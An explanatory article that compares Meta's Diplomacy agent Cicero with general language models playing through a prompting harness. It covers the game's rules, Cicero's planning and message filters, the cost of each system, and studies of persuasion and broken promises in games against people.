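# Whether general frontier models have made specialised game agents such as Cicero obsolete

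## Diplomacy, Cicero and what "obsolete" could mean

Cicero is a computer program that plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate privately and then move armies and fleets across a map of Europe. Meta (2022) announced it on 22 November 2022 as the first artificial intelligence to reach human-level performance in the game. Cicero is a specialised agent, which means it was designed and trained for this one task and can do nothing else. Since 2025 researchers have also had general models play Diplomacy. These are large language models trained on broad data for many uses, and the most capable ones at a given date are called frontier models. A general model reads the position as text and writes back its messages and moves, without any special training on the game. Whether such models have made agents like Cicero obsolete depends partly on what playing Diplomacy well requires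 and partly on what "obsolete" means.

### How the game works

Allan Calhamer designed Diplomacy in the 1950s. The players draw lots for the seven powers of 1901 (Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey), which is the only element of chance. Of the 75 provinces on the board, 34 are supply centres. Russia starts with four and the other powers with three each, which leaves twelve without an owner. Each centre supports one unit, an army or a fleet. After every autumn turn, players with more centres than units may build units, and those with fewer must disband some. A player who holds 18 centres, a majority, wins.

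Most games never get that far. About 60 per cent of the more than 150,000 human games in the archive assembled for *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) ended in a draw. Tournaments therefore often stop at a fixed year and share out points. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) describes a sum-of-squares system, in which a player's share is proportional to the square of the number of centres they hold. If five survivors finish with 10, 8, 7, 5 and 4 centres, the leader gets 100/254 of the points, or 39 per cent. The average over the seven seats is always one seventh, about 14.3 per cent, which is the baseline for any score under this system.

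Each turn begins with players talking privately in twos and threes, where they can promise whatever they like. They then write an order for each of their units in secret, and everyone reveals their orders at the same time. A unit can hold its ground, move to a neighbouring province or support another unit, and a fleet at sea can also convoy an army across the water. Support matters most because all units have the same strength and only one fits in a province, so a lone attacker cannot push out a lone defender. A unit that gives up its own move to support an attack adds its strength to it, and two units beat one. Equal strengths produce a standoff, in which nobody moves. Players can support each other's attacks, which gives them something to negotiate about.

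The official rulebook, Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), states that agreements "do not bind a player to anything he or she may say". In one of its diagrams, a Russian player tells Germany that he will leave Prussia but orders his army there to hold, so the German army trying to enter Prussia and the fleet following it both stay where they were.

A slightly larger case shows how talk and tactics depend on each other. Suppose it is autumn. France owns Belgium and has armies there and in Burgundy, a single German army holds Holland, and England has fleets in the North Sea and the English Channel. France wants to take Holland, but its army in Burgundy cannot support the attack because Burgundy does not border Holland. The North Sea does, and England offers to use its fleet there to support the French army's move from Belgium into Holland.

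If England keeps its word, the French attack on Holland has strength two against one, the German army must retreat, and France gains a centre. If England defects, it orders the North Sea fleet into Belgium with support from the Channel. The French attack is then one against one and fails, so the French army is still in Belgium when England attacks with strength two, and France loses the province.

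France could have defended Belgium by leaving its army there and ordering the one in Burgundy to support it, which would have met the English attack two against two. But support for a unit in place counts only if that unit does not try to move, and England's promise had led France to order the army in Belgium to move.

| | England sends the promised support | England attacks Belgium |
|---|---|---|
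| France advances on Holland | France gains one centre, England none | France loses one centre, England gains it |
| France stays and guards Belgium | Nothing changes | Nothing changes |

If we count only the centres that change hands this turn, and *p* is the probability that England keeps its word, then advancing is worth *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 centres to France and guarding is worth zero. France should therefore advance if it believes *p* is above one half. It has to estimate *p* from what England has said and done so far, and from how much trust England would lose with France and the other players who see the orders if it cheated, because *p* can't be calculated from the board alone. If the game were about to end, England would have a strong reason to attack. With years still to play, it may want a French army on its side next spring more than it wants Belgium now.

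The tactical side is hard on its own. Paquette and colleagues put the average number of possible orders at 26 per unit, so a player with ten units has about 26 to the tenth power, or 140 trillion, combinations to choose from, and the six other players choose at the same time.

Researchers have often studied Diplomacy's tactics by removing the negotiation. In no-press Diplomacy, players can communicate only through their orders. Paquette and colleagues report that players still propose alliances by supporting another player's unit, and that some suggest a draw by ordering a convoy to Switzerland, which no unit may enter. Full-press Diplomacy, the ordinary game, allows free private negotiation. Strong no-press play shows that an agent can handle the strengths and standoffs in the Holland example, but it shows much less about whether the agent can obtain England's help or tell when the offer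 is a trap.

### From Cicero to models that play from a prompt

Cicero was built only to play full-press Diplomacy, in which players negotiate by message. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes how it combines a language model with a planning algorithm, both trained on a large archive of human games. The planner first chooses moves for Cicero and the player it is writing to, and the language model then writes a message consistent with those moves. Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate the training with almost the same position as the one above, in which England asks whether its North Sea fleet should support Belgium, France answers that the army there is moving to Holland, and England agrees to support it in. Cicero played anonymously in an online league and scored more than double the average of its human opponents.

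A general model can be prepared for the same exchange in a different way, by prompting or fine-tuning. Prompting gives the model instructions and the state of the game as text, without changing its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Fine-tuning trains the model further on data from one task, which does change the weights. In either case, software called a harness describes the game to the model, collects its messages and moves, and handles errors.

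In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) published a harness that lets a language model play full-press Diplomacy from a prompt alone. It converts the board into text, lists every legal move, asks again when an answer is late or malformed, and enters a hold if the model still gives no usable order. By their account, earlier work needed either frontier models or fine-tuning, and they repeatedly revised the text description of the board until a fairly small model could finish games reliably. This still took work specific to Diplomacy, but the work went into the harness and the prompt rather than the model's weights.

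The categories overlap in other ways too. Cicero's own language model began as a general one, which Meta's team fine-tuned on Diplomacy messages. For the first message of a game, they also prompted it with samples by expert players. In a blind comparison, people preferred the messages written with these samples 73 per cent of the time, Brown and colleagues report. *DipLLM* (2025), a language model fine-tuned for strategic decisions in Diplomacy, falls between the two categories. Comparing Cicero with a general model therefore means comparing where, and how much, knowledge of the game has been added to each.

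The main systems and test environments appeared in this order:

1. September 2019: Paquette and colleagues introduce DipNet, the first neural-network agent for no-press Diplomacy, which learns by imitating human games and then by self-play, that is, by playing against copies of itself.
2. June 2020 to October 2022: three further papers develop no-press agents. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) applies reinforcement learning, or learning from reward; *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) follows; and *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) adds a penalty for straying from what human players would do.
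3. November 2022: Meta publishes Cicero, which plays full-press with people.
4. June to August 2025: *DipLLM* brings fine-tuning of a language model to the game, and Duffy and colleagues release their harness for prompted models.
5. June to October 2026: negotiation tests for language-model agents spread to other settings, with an open-ended bargaining game in *SidConArena* (2026) and trade talks in *TradeWar* (2026). Both cite the Diplomacy research as earlier work.

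### Four meanings of "obsolete"

Someone who calls Cicero obsolete may be making any of four claims:

1. A general model does better than the specialised agent in games against people.
2. A general model beats the specialised agent when the two play at the same board.
3. A general model reaches the same quality of play at lower cost.
4. Nobody has a reason left to choose the specialised agent, on any ground, safety included.

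In chess the first two would nearly coincide. Chess is a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, and Bakhtin and colleagues point out that in finite games of this kind, self-play with enough computation leads to a policy that no opponent can beat on average. Strength is therefore close to a single quantity in chess, but not in Diplomacy, where a good move depends on how the other players behave. In the Holland example, with invented numbers, an agent that has learned to accept such offers gains on average 0.4 of a centre per offer among people who honour them 70 per cent of the time. Among machines that honour 30 per cent, the same agent loses 0.4 per offer, though it has not become any weaker. Bakhtin and colleagues report a real case in the other direction, in which a self-play algorithm that was superhuman in two-player versions of Diplomacy did poorly at tables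 with several people because its policy did not fit what human allies expected. Beating other machines would therefore not show that a general model negotiates well with people, nor would success with people show that it could beat Cicero.

Direct play is also awkward to arrange because Diplomacy has seven players. Paquette and colleagues gave one power to one agent and the other six to copies of its rival. The six copies share the same habits, which may help them cooperate or make them easier for the lone agent to predict, so the result can change when the roles are reversed. A no-press match between Cicero's planner and a prompted model would test tactics but not the negotiation Cicero was built for.

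The systems can also be compared on cost. Before claiming that a general model reaches the same quality for less money, one has to decide whether quality means performance against people or against machines. Meta paid to build Cicero for a single game, while the developer of a general model spreads the training cost over all its uses. Someone who wants a Diplomacy player therefore pays only for a harness and the computation each game uses. A general model could easily be cheaper to obtain than Cicero but more expensive to run. It could also play worse than Cicero and still be the sensible choice for someone who needs an adequate opponent by next week, or win every match but be too expensive for a board game.

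The claim that there is no reason left to use Cicero is the hardest to defend, because a single good reason refutes it. Even if a general model plays better, there can be other reasons to use Cicero. Meta itself noted that Cicero can only play Diplomacy. For some purposes that is an advantage, because a system with no other abilities can't be diverted to other uses. Cicero also plans its moves before it writes its messages, so people can in principle inspect the plan and check it against what Cicero says and the orders it then gives. How much safety either property adds is debatable, and game results can't settle the question.

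The reverse inference is stronger. If nobody had any reason left to choose Cicero, a general model would have to at least match it, but not necessarily beat it, against people, in direct play and on cost.

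## What Cicero was built from, and what a prompted general model needs

Each turn, a general model in Duffy and colleagues' harness has the same job as Cicero, so comparing the two step by step shows what each system needed and what it cost.

### One turn of Cicero

Suppose Cicero plays France in the Holland position, and England has just offered support from its North Sea fleet. Cicero forecasts every player's orders, plans its own, decides what to propose, writes a message and checks it. Bakhtin and colleagues designed it to replan whenever it sends or receives a message, because any message can change what the players will do.

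The forecast starts from a network that learned to imitate human players. It reads the board, the recent orders and Cicero's own conversations, and assigns probabilities to possible sets of orders for each power. Bakhtin and colleagues call this distribution the anchor policy. There are too many possible sets of orders to examine, so Cicero works with a shortlist of 35 per player. Brown and colleagues explain that Cicero takes 30 candidates from the imitation network and 30 from a network trained by self-play, which can supply strong moves that people rarely make. It then keeps the 35 that the imitation network rates most likely.

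A network trained only to imitate human players is easy to fool. In one opening position, Brown and colleagues found that such a network put the probability that England would ship an army to Norway at about 94 per cent. When they added a message from Russia thanking England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, which England had not agreed to do, the network put the probability of the move to Belgium at 85 per cent. Their explanation is that such messages usually follow a real agreement in human games, so the network had learned to treat the thanks as a sign that the move was coming.

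Cicero therefore uses the imitation network only as the starting point for human-regularised planning, which searches for strong moves but penalises those that people would be unlikely to make. The algorithm, piKL, assumes that each player *i* chooses a policy (a probability for each possible set of orders) that maximises

U_i = u_i(π_i, π_−i) − λ · D_KL(π_i ‖ τ_i)

Here π_i is the player's policy, π_−i is everyone else's policies, and u_i is the player's expected final score. The anchor policy is τ_i. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum over all moves *a* of π_i(*a*) · log(π_i(*a*)/τ_i(*a*)). It is zero when the player does exactly what the imitation network predicts, and it grows as the player shifts towards moves that a human would seldom choose. The number λ sets how heavily this divergence is penalised, so a player with a higher λ behaves more like the humans in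 the archive and puts less weight on getting the best score.

With the other players' moves fixed, the best policy makes each move's probability proportional to τ_i(*a*) · exp(u_i(*a*)/λ). Suppose the imitation network has read England's offer and gives 80 per cent to England sending the support and 20 per cent to it attacking Belgium. Suppose also that the attack would raise England's expected score by 0.02, on a scale where winning the whole game is worth 1. (Both figures are invented.) The forecast then depends heavily on λ:

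| λ | Factor by which the odds of an attack rise | Probability that England attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.07 | 21% |
| 0.03 | 1.9 | 33% |
| 0.01 | 7.4 | 65% |
| 0.001 | about 485 million | nearly 100% |

Cicero draws λ at random from six values between 0.001 and 0.3, which allows both for opponents who mean what they write and for opponents who calculate their own advantage. Averaged over the six, England attacks with a probability of about 57 per cent and keeps its word with a probability of about 43 per cent. (This leaves out a further adjustment of λ for how uncertain the position is.) France should advance on Holland only if England is more likely than not to keep its word, so it should stay and guard Belgium. A player who trusted the imitation network's estimate of 80 per cent would have advanced and probably lost Belgium.

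Cicero runs this calculation separately with each of the six other players, using only its conversation with that player, because the others have not read that conversation. It then combines the six forecasts, allowing for the chance that other players have privately agreed to act together, and picks the orders with the best expected score for itself. A much weaker penalty, with λ at 0.003, still favours orders that fit what Cicero has written. If the imitation network gives one option four times the probability of another, Cicero chooses the less likely one only if its expected score is at least about 0.004 higher.

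The expected scores come from another network, which estimates how a game will end from a given position. Human games alone could not train it well, because the archive held only about 100,000 final results, and a game's result is a very noisy measure of how good a position was halfway through. The team therefore used self-play, with a penalty that kept the play close to human habits. These games had no messages, because simulating the conversations would have taken an enormous amount of computation. To make up for this, the penalty compared the combined moves of all seven players with those in human games, where players who had talked privately often coordinated their moves. When Brown and colleagues replaced this network with one trained only on human games, Cicero's average score against six imitation agents fell from 32.0 to 25.8 per cent.

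### From a plan to a message

To decide what to write to England, Cicero chooses an intent, which is a set of planned moves for itself and England. For its own moves, it uses the orders it currently plans to play. For England's, it considers orders that England might plausibly give and that people would plausibly discuss at this point, and picks the ones that would help Cicero most. A network that imitates human players adds likely moves for the following turn.

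The fine-tuned language model that writes the message has 2.7 billion parameters. During play it receives the conversation, the board, recent orders, the intent and a label for the player's rating. The label is always set to the top fifth of players so that the model imitates the better ones.

The intent has a visible effect on the messages. In one position, Bakhtin and colleagues gave the model three different plans for England. When the plan was to take Belgium with French help, the message to France was "Mind supporting Edi - Bel?", a request to support an army's move from Edinburgh to Belgium. When the plan was to help France take Belgium, the model offered support instead. Diplomacy experts also rated messages in 126 situations without knowing which version of the model had produced them:

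| Information given to the language model | Fits the board | Fits the plan | Notably high quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 62% | 76% | 21% |
| Conversation and board | 84% | 83% | 29% |
| Conversation, board and intent | 87% | 93% | 37% |

The experts were members of the research team and chose situations they found interesting, so the absolute levels may not hold for ordinary play. The comparison between versions is more reliable because all versions faced the same situations. Information about the board mostly helped the model avoid impossible statements, and the intent mostly helped keep its messages consistent with the plan.

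Even with an intent, the model wrote many bad messages. Cicero therefore puts each one through a series of filters:

- Sixteen classifiers look for nonsense. The team trained them to tell real human messages from spoiled ones, for instance messages with the wrong province name or the wrong number of armies. They caught 83 per cent of the nonsense in a small test set. In the league games they threw out 53 per cent of everything the language model wrote.
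- Another check discards a message if it would make Cicero's planned orders look less likely. It caught 65 per cent of the messages that contradicted the plan and also discarded 24 per cent of the others. The test set had only 20 contradictory messages, so 65 per cent means 13 of them.
- A value filter looks for messages that give away too much. It estimates how each of eight candidate messages would change the recipient's behaviour and, when the differences are large, drops the three that would cost Cicero most. If Cicero were England and planned to attack Belgium, this filter should remove a message that warned France.
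- Hand-written rules block exact repeats, strings of very short messages, abuse and about 100 words and phrases, such as "timezone" and "previous game". The language model had picked these up from human chat and used them to invent facts about its personal life.

A separate network decides whether to message a player. The team added rules here too, because the best human players sent almost two and a half times as many messages as the average, and a network that imitated the average would have sent too few. When negotiation ends, Cicero plays the last set of orders it planned.

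Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that some bad messages still got through. They also note that Cicero's design is limited because it considers only a message's effect on the current turn's moves and does not model how the message might change a relationship over the rest of the game.

### The data, labels and hardware behind Cicero

Meta licensed the training data from webDiplomacy, a website where people play Diplomacy. The archive contained 125,261 games, of which 40,408 included conversations. Those conversations totalled 12,901,662 messages, or about 319 per game. The site removed names and personal details before handing the data over. Meta's team published Cicero's code but said it would not release the messages, so others can study the method but cannot retrain the language model on the same data.

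The archive contained players' messages and orders, but not the intent, or plan, that each message expressed. The final orders would often have been the wrong labels, because players lie or change their minds later in the turn. Nobody could label nearly 13 million messages by hand, so the team trained a network to do it.

This network learned to predict players' orders from their conversations. Before training the final version, the team removed turns in which players had probably lied. They used an earlier dialogue model to estimate how likely a player was to open the next turn with a message such as "you lied to me last turn", and dropped the 5 per cent of turns where this was most likely. To label a message, they gave the network the conversation up to that message and added invented lines in which both players wrote "I've entered those orders", so that it predicted orders as if the conversation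 had ended in agreement.

Brown and colleagues checked the labels against 194 messages they had marked by hand. For instance, a request to move Munich to Burgundy should produce that order. The basic network got 77 per cent right. Starting from a network already trained on Diplomacy dialogue raised this to 87 per cent, adding the invented agreement raised it to 93, and removing suspected lies raised it to 97. The test set is small, but each step brought a clear gain and depended on knowing how people talk in Diplomacy.

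The team trained Cicero's language model for 100,000 steps on 256 Nvidia V100 graphics processors (GPUs), and the network that labelled intents for 250,000 steps on 128. The network that imitated human moves without reading messages was trained on 32. Brown and colleagues do not report how long these runs took or what hardware the self-play used, so the cost of training Cicero can't be calculated. They list eleven kinds of network. Seven ran during play, counting the 16 classifiers as one, and the other four were used only in training.

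The paper has 26 authors. It lists 19 as working on algorithms, code and experiments, three as contributing Diplomacy expertise and labelled data, two as helping to collect data and two as managing the team. Authors may have worked on the project for very different lengths of time, so their number is only a rough measure of the labour.

### What the harness does in the same turn

When a general model plays France, Duffy and colleagues' harness has to supply in text whatever the model needs to know about the position.

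An existing Diplomacy program tracks the board and works out the results of orders. The harness turns its output into a written entry for each territory the player holds. For an Italian army in Venice, the entry lists the neighbouring provinces, such as Tyrolia and Trieste, and who controls them. It also gives the nearest foreign units and the nearest supply centres that Italy does not own, with the route to each. The software computes the shortest routes separately for armies and fleets, because armies cannot enter sea provinces. Duffy and colleagues found this format essential for complicated attacks, particularly with models that struggled with the map's layout.

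The entry then lists each unit's possible moves and the units that could support them. It does not list how a player could support other powers' units, and the instructions leave the model to work this out from the map. In the Holland example, a model playing England would have to discover for itself that its fleet in the North Sea can help the French army, which is the kind of help players negotiate about.

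The seven models negotiate in rounds, three per turn in the main tests, and all write at the same time. They can send messages privately or to everyone. Every's *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy*, the project's public page, gives a limit of five messages per power.

After negotiating, the model records in a private diary what the players agreed, which orders it intends to give and whether it means to keep its promises. It also updates its goals and labels every other power as an enemy, unfriendly, neutral, friendly or an ally. The model chooses these labels itself, according to the version Duffy and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026. The harness feeds the diary and labels back to the model in later turns, so the model, unlike Cicero, has an explicit record of each relationship over the whole game.

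To get orders, the harness sends the model its goals, relationships and diary, along with the order history, the map and the list of possible orders. The model writes out its reasoning and then its orders in a fixed format. If the harness gets no usable reply, it waits 30 seconds before asking again. In negotiation, a model that still gives no usable reply sends no message. According to Every's *How We Made AI Diplomacy Work*, the system gives the models summaries of each turn, and the team made its prompts and code public.

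Very little of this corresponds to Cicero's planner. The harness does not calculate what the other players are likely to do, estimate how a set of orders would score, or compare a message with a plan. Any forecasting happens in the general model's reasoning. Cicero also plans its orders before it writes a message, whereas the prompted model records its intended orders in a diary after the negotiation. The diary entry may describe a real plan, but the harness does not make the orders follow it.

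### Revising the prompt

The first versions of the harness produced timid play. Many models ordered their units to hold far too often, perhaps because they had seen little about Diplomacy strategy in training, Duffy and colleagues suggest. A unit that holds can't take a new supply centre. The team rewrote the instructions three times and measured how Mistral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters, responded:

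| Version | Main change | Orders that were holds |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Brief instructions | 58.9% |
| 1 | An order of priorities, with the player's own attacks first | 45.8% |
| 2 | An argument that holding wastes turns and that even failed attacks tie down enemies | 40.8% |
| 3 | Absolute language, numerical targets and more examples of support orders | 24.1% |

The third version includes the line "HOLDS = 0% WIN RATE" and compares the player's units to "conquistadors, not castle guards". With these instructions, another small model, Devstral-Small, won nine games out of ten as France, up from three out of ten with the baseline, and took nearly twice as many supply centres.

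Ten games per version is a small sample. Still, if the two prompts were equally good, a gap this large would appear by chance only about one time in fifty (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.02). It is less clear how well the result would apply to games against other opponents. Many of the smaller models hold with more than half of their units by default, and constant attack may work better against them than against people who counterattack.

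Duffy and colleagues also tested individual changes by replaying a single turn between 30 and 120 times. This used about one eightieth of the text processing that full games would have needed. Three changes helped:

1. repeating the possible moves in a short list
2. explaining support orders and adding 12 worked examples
3. leaving out the history of earlier orders, which the model tended to copy

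Explaining support to the model did little to improve its support orders. Most of the improvement was in ordinary moves. This suggests that telling the model what it was doing wrong was not enough to fix the fault.

In the benchmark, which used the plain baseline prompts, the game program rejected between 6 and 14 per cent of the models' orders as invalid. A supported attack needs two valid orders, so if errors are independent, 12 to 26 per cent of such attacks will include at least one invalid order. For most models the number of invalid orders per turn grew with the number of units, but for OpenAI's o3 and o3-pro it hardly rose. Cicero's planner avoids this problem because it considers only legal orders. The tested models all date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates may be too high for newer ones.

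### What each system costs

The two projects spent their effort in very different places:

| | Cicero | General model in the harness |
|---|---|---|
| Game data | 125,261 human games, including 12.9 million messages | No human games, but many test games and replays to improve the prompts |
| Training for Diplomacy | Eleven kinds of network and a self-play stage, with up to 256 GPUs for one network | None |
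| Engineering | Planner, intent labels, 16 classifiers and hand-written message rules; 26 authors | Board text, lists of orders, diary, retries and months of work on prompts; seven authors |
| Cost per game | Roughly 3 to 100 GPU-hours (estimate explained below) | $0.75 to $12.50 |
| Transfer to another game | The planning method can move, but the networks, labels and filters need new data | The model can move unchanged, but the board text, lists of orders and prompts need rewriting |

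In the benchmark by Duffy and colleagues, each general model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small. The 20 games cost $15 with Mistral-Small and $250 with o3, or $0.75 and $12.50 per game.

These figures probably cover all seven players. If so, the $0.75 paid for seven small models of about the same size, or about 11 cents each, and nearly $12 of the $12.50 went on o3 alone. A game with o3 in every seat would then cost about $83. The games could also run until 1925, or 25 game years, while Cicero's league games stopped after eight. Scaled in proportion, an eight-year game would cost between $0.24 and $4. This is approximate, because some games end early and prompts grow longer as players gain units.

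The computing power needed to run Cicero is less certain, but the supplement gives enough detail for an estimate. In the league, Meta's team used seven machines with eight GPUs each, one for each of the six players Cicero wrote to and one to keep its orders up to date. The 40 games took 72 hours of play, or 1.8 hours each, so the 56 GPUs used about 100 GPU-hours per game. Much of this hardware was there for speed, since players had only five minutes to negotiate each turn. Cicero sent about 130 messages per game and took 10 to 30 seconds to write each one. In a slower game, a single machine could write them one after another in about 20 to 65 minutes, using 3 to 9 GPU-hours, plus some time for planning orders.

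At an illustrative price of one dollar per GPU-hour, a game with Cicero would cost between $3 and $100. On these assumptions, the general model costs no more to run than Cicero and may cost much less. This does not show that the two play equally well, because the benchmark tested the general models against small language models rather than people.

The difference in development cost is larger and more certain. A new user of the harness can switch to a better model as soon as one appears, without gathering data or training anything. To upgrade Cicero's language model, developers would have to train the new one on the message archive and then probably adjust the filters to its mistakes.

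The difference is even larger for a new game. Parts of Cicero's method would carry over, since Brown and colleagues report that piKL predicts strong human players better than imitation alone in chess, Go and the card game Hanabi. But a Cicero for a new negotiation game would need a large record of human play and talk, which many games lack. The harness's diary, relationship labels and retries would suit other negotiation games with small changes, though somebody would still have to describe the new board in text and find by trial and error which instructions lead to sensible play.

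### Whether the prompted model uses "zero data"

The general model plays Diplomacy with zero data only in the sense that nobody had to collect human games for it or train it on them. It still depends on three other things.

One is pretraining, the initial training on a huge body of text, which the model's developer paid for. That text may well include Diplomacy rulebooks, strategy articles and forum discussions, since people have written about the game online for decades. Duffy and colleagues' results do not show how much of this the models had seen. The high rate of holds suggests that they had not absorbed much strategy. However, Kimi-K2, playing France, offered Italy "a DMZ in the Alps". Diplomacy players often use this abbreviation for a demilitarised zone, a region that both sides agree to leave empty, but it is also an ordinary military term, so the example proves little. A better test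 would be to rename the provinces and redraw the borders. A model that relied on remembered openings should then play much worse, while one that reasoned from the lists of neighbouring provinces should not.

The harness also contains human knowledge of the game. People decided that a player should see the nearest enemy units, that holds usually waste a turn and that a model needs examples of support orders. The prompted model received more explicit strategic advice than Cicero. Cicero learned its moves from human games and self-play, and its hand-written rules mostly govern its messages.

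Finally, the team tuned its prompts on data from test games by watching what the models did, changing the text and measuring again. The models' weights stayed the same, but the prompts may work better with the models and opponents in those tests than with others.

Cicero's language model was also pretrained on internet text, but the general models gained much more from it. Even the small ones in these tests have 24 billion parameters, about nine times as many as Cicero's language model. *DipLLM* also relies on a language model's pretraining and adds relatively little fine-tuning, because the older methods need a great deal of computation to generate their training games.

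## Evidence from games against people

A general model is cheaper to obtain than Cicero, but it can replace Cicero as a player only if it plays about as well against people, since that is how Meta tested Cicero.

### Cicero in the online league

Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, Meta's team entered Cicero in a "blitz" league on webDiplomacy, in which players had five minutes to negotiate each turn. Games stopped at the end of the in-game year 1908 and used sum-of-squares scoring. Cicero played 40 games against 82 people and sent 5,277 messages. Bakhtin and colleagues report that Cicero's average score was 25.8 per cent and its opponents' was 12.4 per cent.

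The seven players' shares in a game add up to 100 per cent, so if Cicero averages 25.8 per cent, the other six must average (100 − 25.8)/6, or 12.4 per cent. Cicero scored more than double the human average, but part of that gap exists because its own high score lowered the average. Its score was 1.8 times the 14.3 per cent that each player would average if all seven were equally skilled.

The paper gives no margin of error for the league score, but the team's simulations allow a rough estimate. In 280 simulated games, a version of Cicero that also averaged 25.8 per cent had a margin of 1.5 points. If that is a standard error, scores in single games had a standard deviation of about 25 points. Over 40 league games, the same variation gives a standard error of about 4 points and a 95 per cent interval from roughly 18 to 34 per cent. Cicero was almost certainly better than the average league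 player, but 40 games are too few to measure precisely how much better.

Cicero's rank is even less certain. It came tenth of 83 participants, but six of the nine people above it had played only one game. Among the 46 participants who played more than one game it came fourth, which is the source of the "top 10%" figure in Meta's announcement. Among the 19 who played at least five games it came second, behind someone who averaged 35.1 per cent over 11 games. A score from 11 games could easily be 15 points too high or too low, so the results don't show which of the two was stronger.

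The supplement lists every participant's average, which makes it possible to separate the regulars from the occasional players:

| | Participants | Games played | Average score per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero | 1 | 40 | 25.8% |
| People with five or more games | 18 | 129 | 14.4% |
| People with one to four games | 64 | 111 | 10.0% |

Cicero's success came partly from beating occasional players, though it also did much better than the regulars. Fourteen people scored nothing, so the players were not all experts. Cicero also won an eight-game tournament within the league. The tournament ranked players by their best three results, but only six of the 21 entrants played five or more games, so most had few results to count.

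The fast games probably suited Cicero, because it could write to six players at once while a person has to type to one at a time. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that time pressure also helped to hide Cicero's mistakes, and they expect longer negotiations to be harder for it. The blogger Zvi argued that the fixed ending in game year 1908 helped Cicero, but a commenter replied that it had probably hurt, because the bot handled endgame tactics well.

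The other players did not know that Cicero was a machine. Meta's team withheld this because, in earlier no-press experiments, several people had tried to identify the bot so they could attack it. The site also hid usernames during games, so nobody could learn Cicero's habits in one game and use them in the next. Only one player voiced a suspicion, in a chat after a game. The league therefore measured how well Cicero does when people treat it as a person.

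The league data also suggest that better cooperation was not why Cicero won, since it scored twice as much as its opponents while cooperating less effectively than they did. Bakhtin and colleagues counted how often one player supported another's move and the other player made it. People averaged 3.5 such coordinated moves per game and Cicero 2.6. The orders Cicero had planned before anyone wrote a message would have produced 2.1, so negotiation added about half a coordinated move per game.

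### Games in which people knew about the machine

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) examined whether Cicero won through negotiation or through its choice of moves. The researchers ran 24 games, each with two to four people and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats, for a total of 69 human seats and 99 Cicero seats. They recruited players from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours, for a total of more than 200 hours of human play. Each turn allowed ten minutes for negotiation, and the players knew beforehand that a computer was taking part.

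A copy of Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. This is less lopsided than it sounds, because Cicero held 59 per cent of the seats and would have won about 14 games if everyone had been equally good. Luck alone would produce 20 or more wins only about once in a hundred such experiments. A fairer comparison is between people and Cicero playing the same power, by the average number of supply centres they held at the end:

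| Power | People | Cicero | Cicero's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 1.0 | 7.9 | 6.9 |
| Turkey | 1.1 | 6.9 | 5.8 |
| Russia | 3.3 | 5.5 | 2.2 |
| Germany | 4.7 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| England | 2.4 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| France | 6.7 | 7.7 | 1.0 |
| Italy | 3.9 | 4.1 | 0.2 |

Cicero did better than the human average with every power. Some of the human averages come from very few games (people played England only five times), but the gaps for Austria and Turkey are very large.

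To study the negotiation separately, the researchers needed to know which moves each message was about. They used abstract meaning representation, a notation that records who does what to whom in a sentence, and extended it with Diplomacy terms. Annotators marked up 8,878 utterances from earlier human games, about half of which contained nothing about moves. The team then trained a parser, a program that produces this notation automatically. Training raised the parser's agreement with the annotators from 22.8 to 66.6 out of 100.

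People also entered the orders they had in mind before each negotiation began, and Cicero's intents served the same purpose. This let the researchers define two events:

- Persuasion: a player gives an order that someone else suggested and that was not in the player's original plan.
- A broken commitment: a player says they will make a move, or agrees to make it, and then does not order it.

In the Holland example, England persuaded France if France had planned to keep its army in Belgium and attacked Holland only because England suggested it. If the promised support from the North Sea then failed to arrive, England also broke a commitment.

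People and Cicero each tried to persuade others in about 8 per cent of their messages. People took up 21.1 per cent of the suggestions from other people but only 10.9 per cent of those from Cicero. The 21.1 per cent figure is imprecise because it rests on roughly 180 attempts, but a twofold gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The detector was fairly reliable here. When the team checked it by hand, 81 per cent of the cases it flagged were real, and it found 72 per cent of the real cases.

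The evidence on deception is weaker. The parser found broken commitments in 1.5 per cent of people's messages to each other and 0.76 per cent of Cicero's messages to people, but only about half of the cases it flagged were real. Cicero's rate is also low partly because it was designed to base its messages on the moves it plans to make. A low rate doesn't show whether a player is bad at deception or doesn't attempt it.

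The results also don't show how persuasive Cicero would be to someone who took it for a person, because the players knew that a machine was at the table and treated it with suspicion. They marked 14.4 per cent of Cicero's messages as lies, against 7.1 per cent of those from people. They also lied to it more often. By their own labels, 273 of about 5,150 messages to Cicero were lies (5.3 per cent), against 45 of about 2,280 to other people (2.0 per cent). Wongkamjan and colleagues divide both counts by all the messages people sent, which gives 3.7 and 0.6 per cent and makes the gap look larger than it is. Some of Cicero's weakness at persuasion may therefore come from people's unwillingness to be persuaded by a machine, which a general model would also face.

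It is unclear how well the players could tell which opponents were machines. Their F-score, which combines the share of a player's identifications that are right with the share of the machines the player finds, rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end. But about two thirds of a typical player's opponents were copies of Cicero. If the score counts correct identifications of Cicero, a player who called every opponent a machine would get about 0.8.

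Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games without people, in which three copies of Cicero could send messages and four could not. Depending on the game, the three wrote normally, sent only the parts of their messages that concerned moves, or sent random messages from old games. The content of the messages made almost no difference to how well the copies did. In the best condition they gained 0.2 supply centres over random messages (interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France rather than Russia was worth 2.8.

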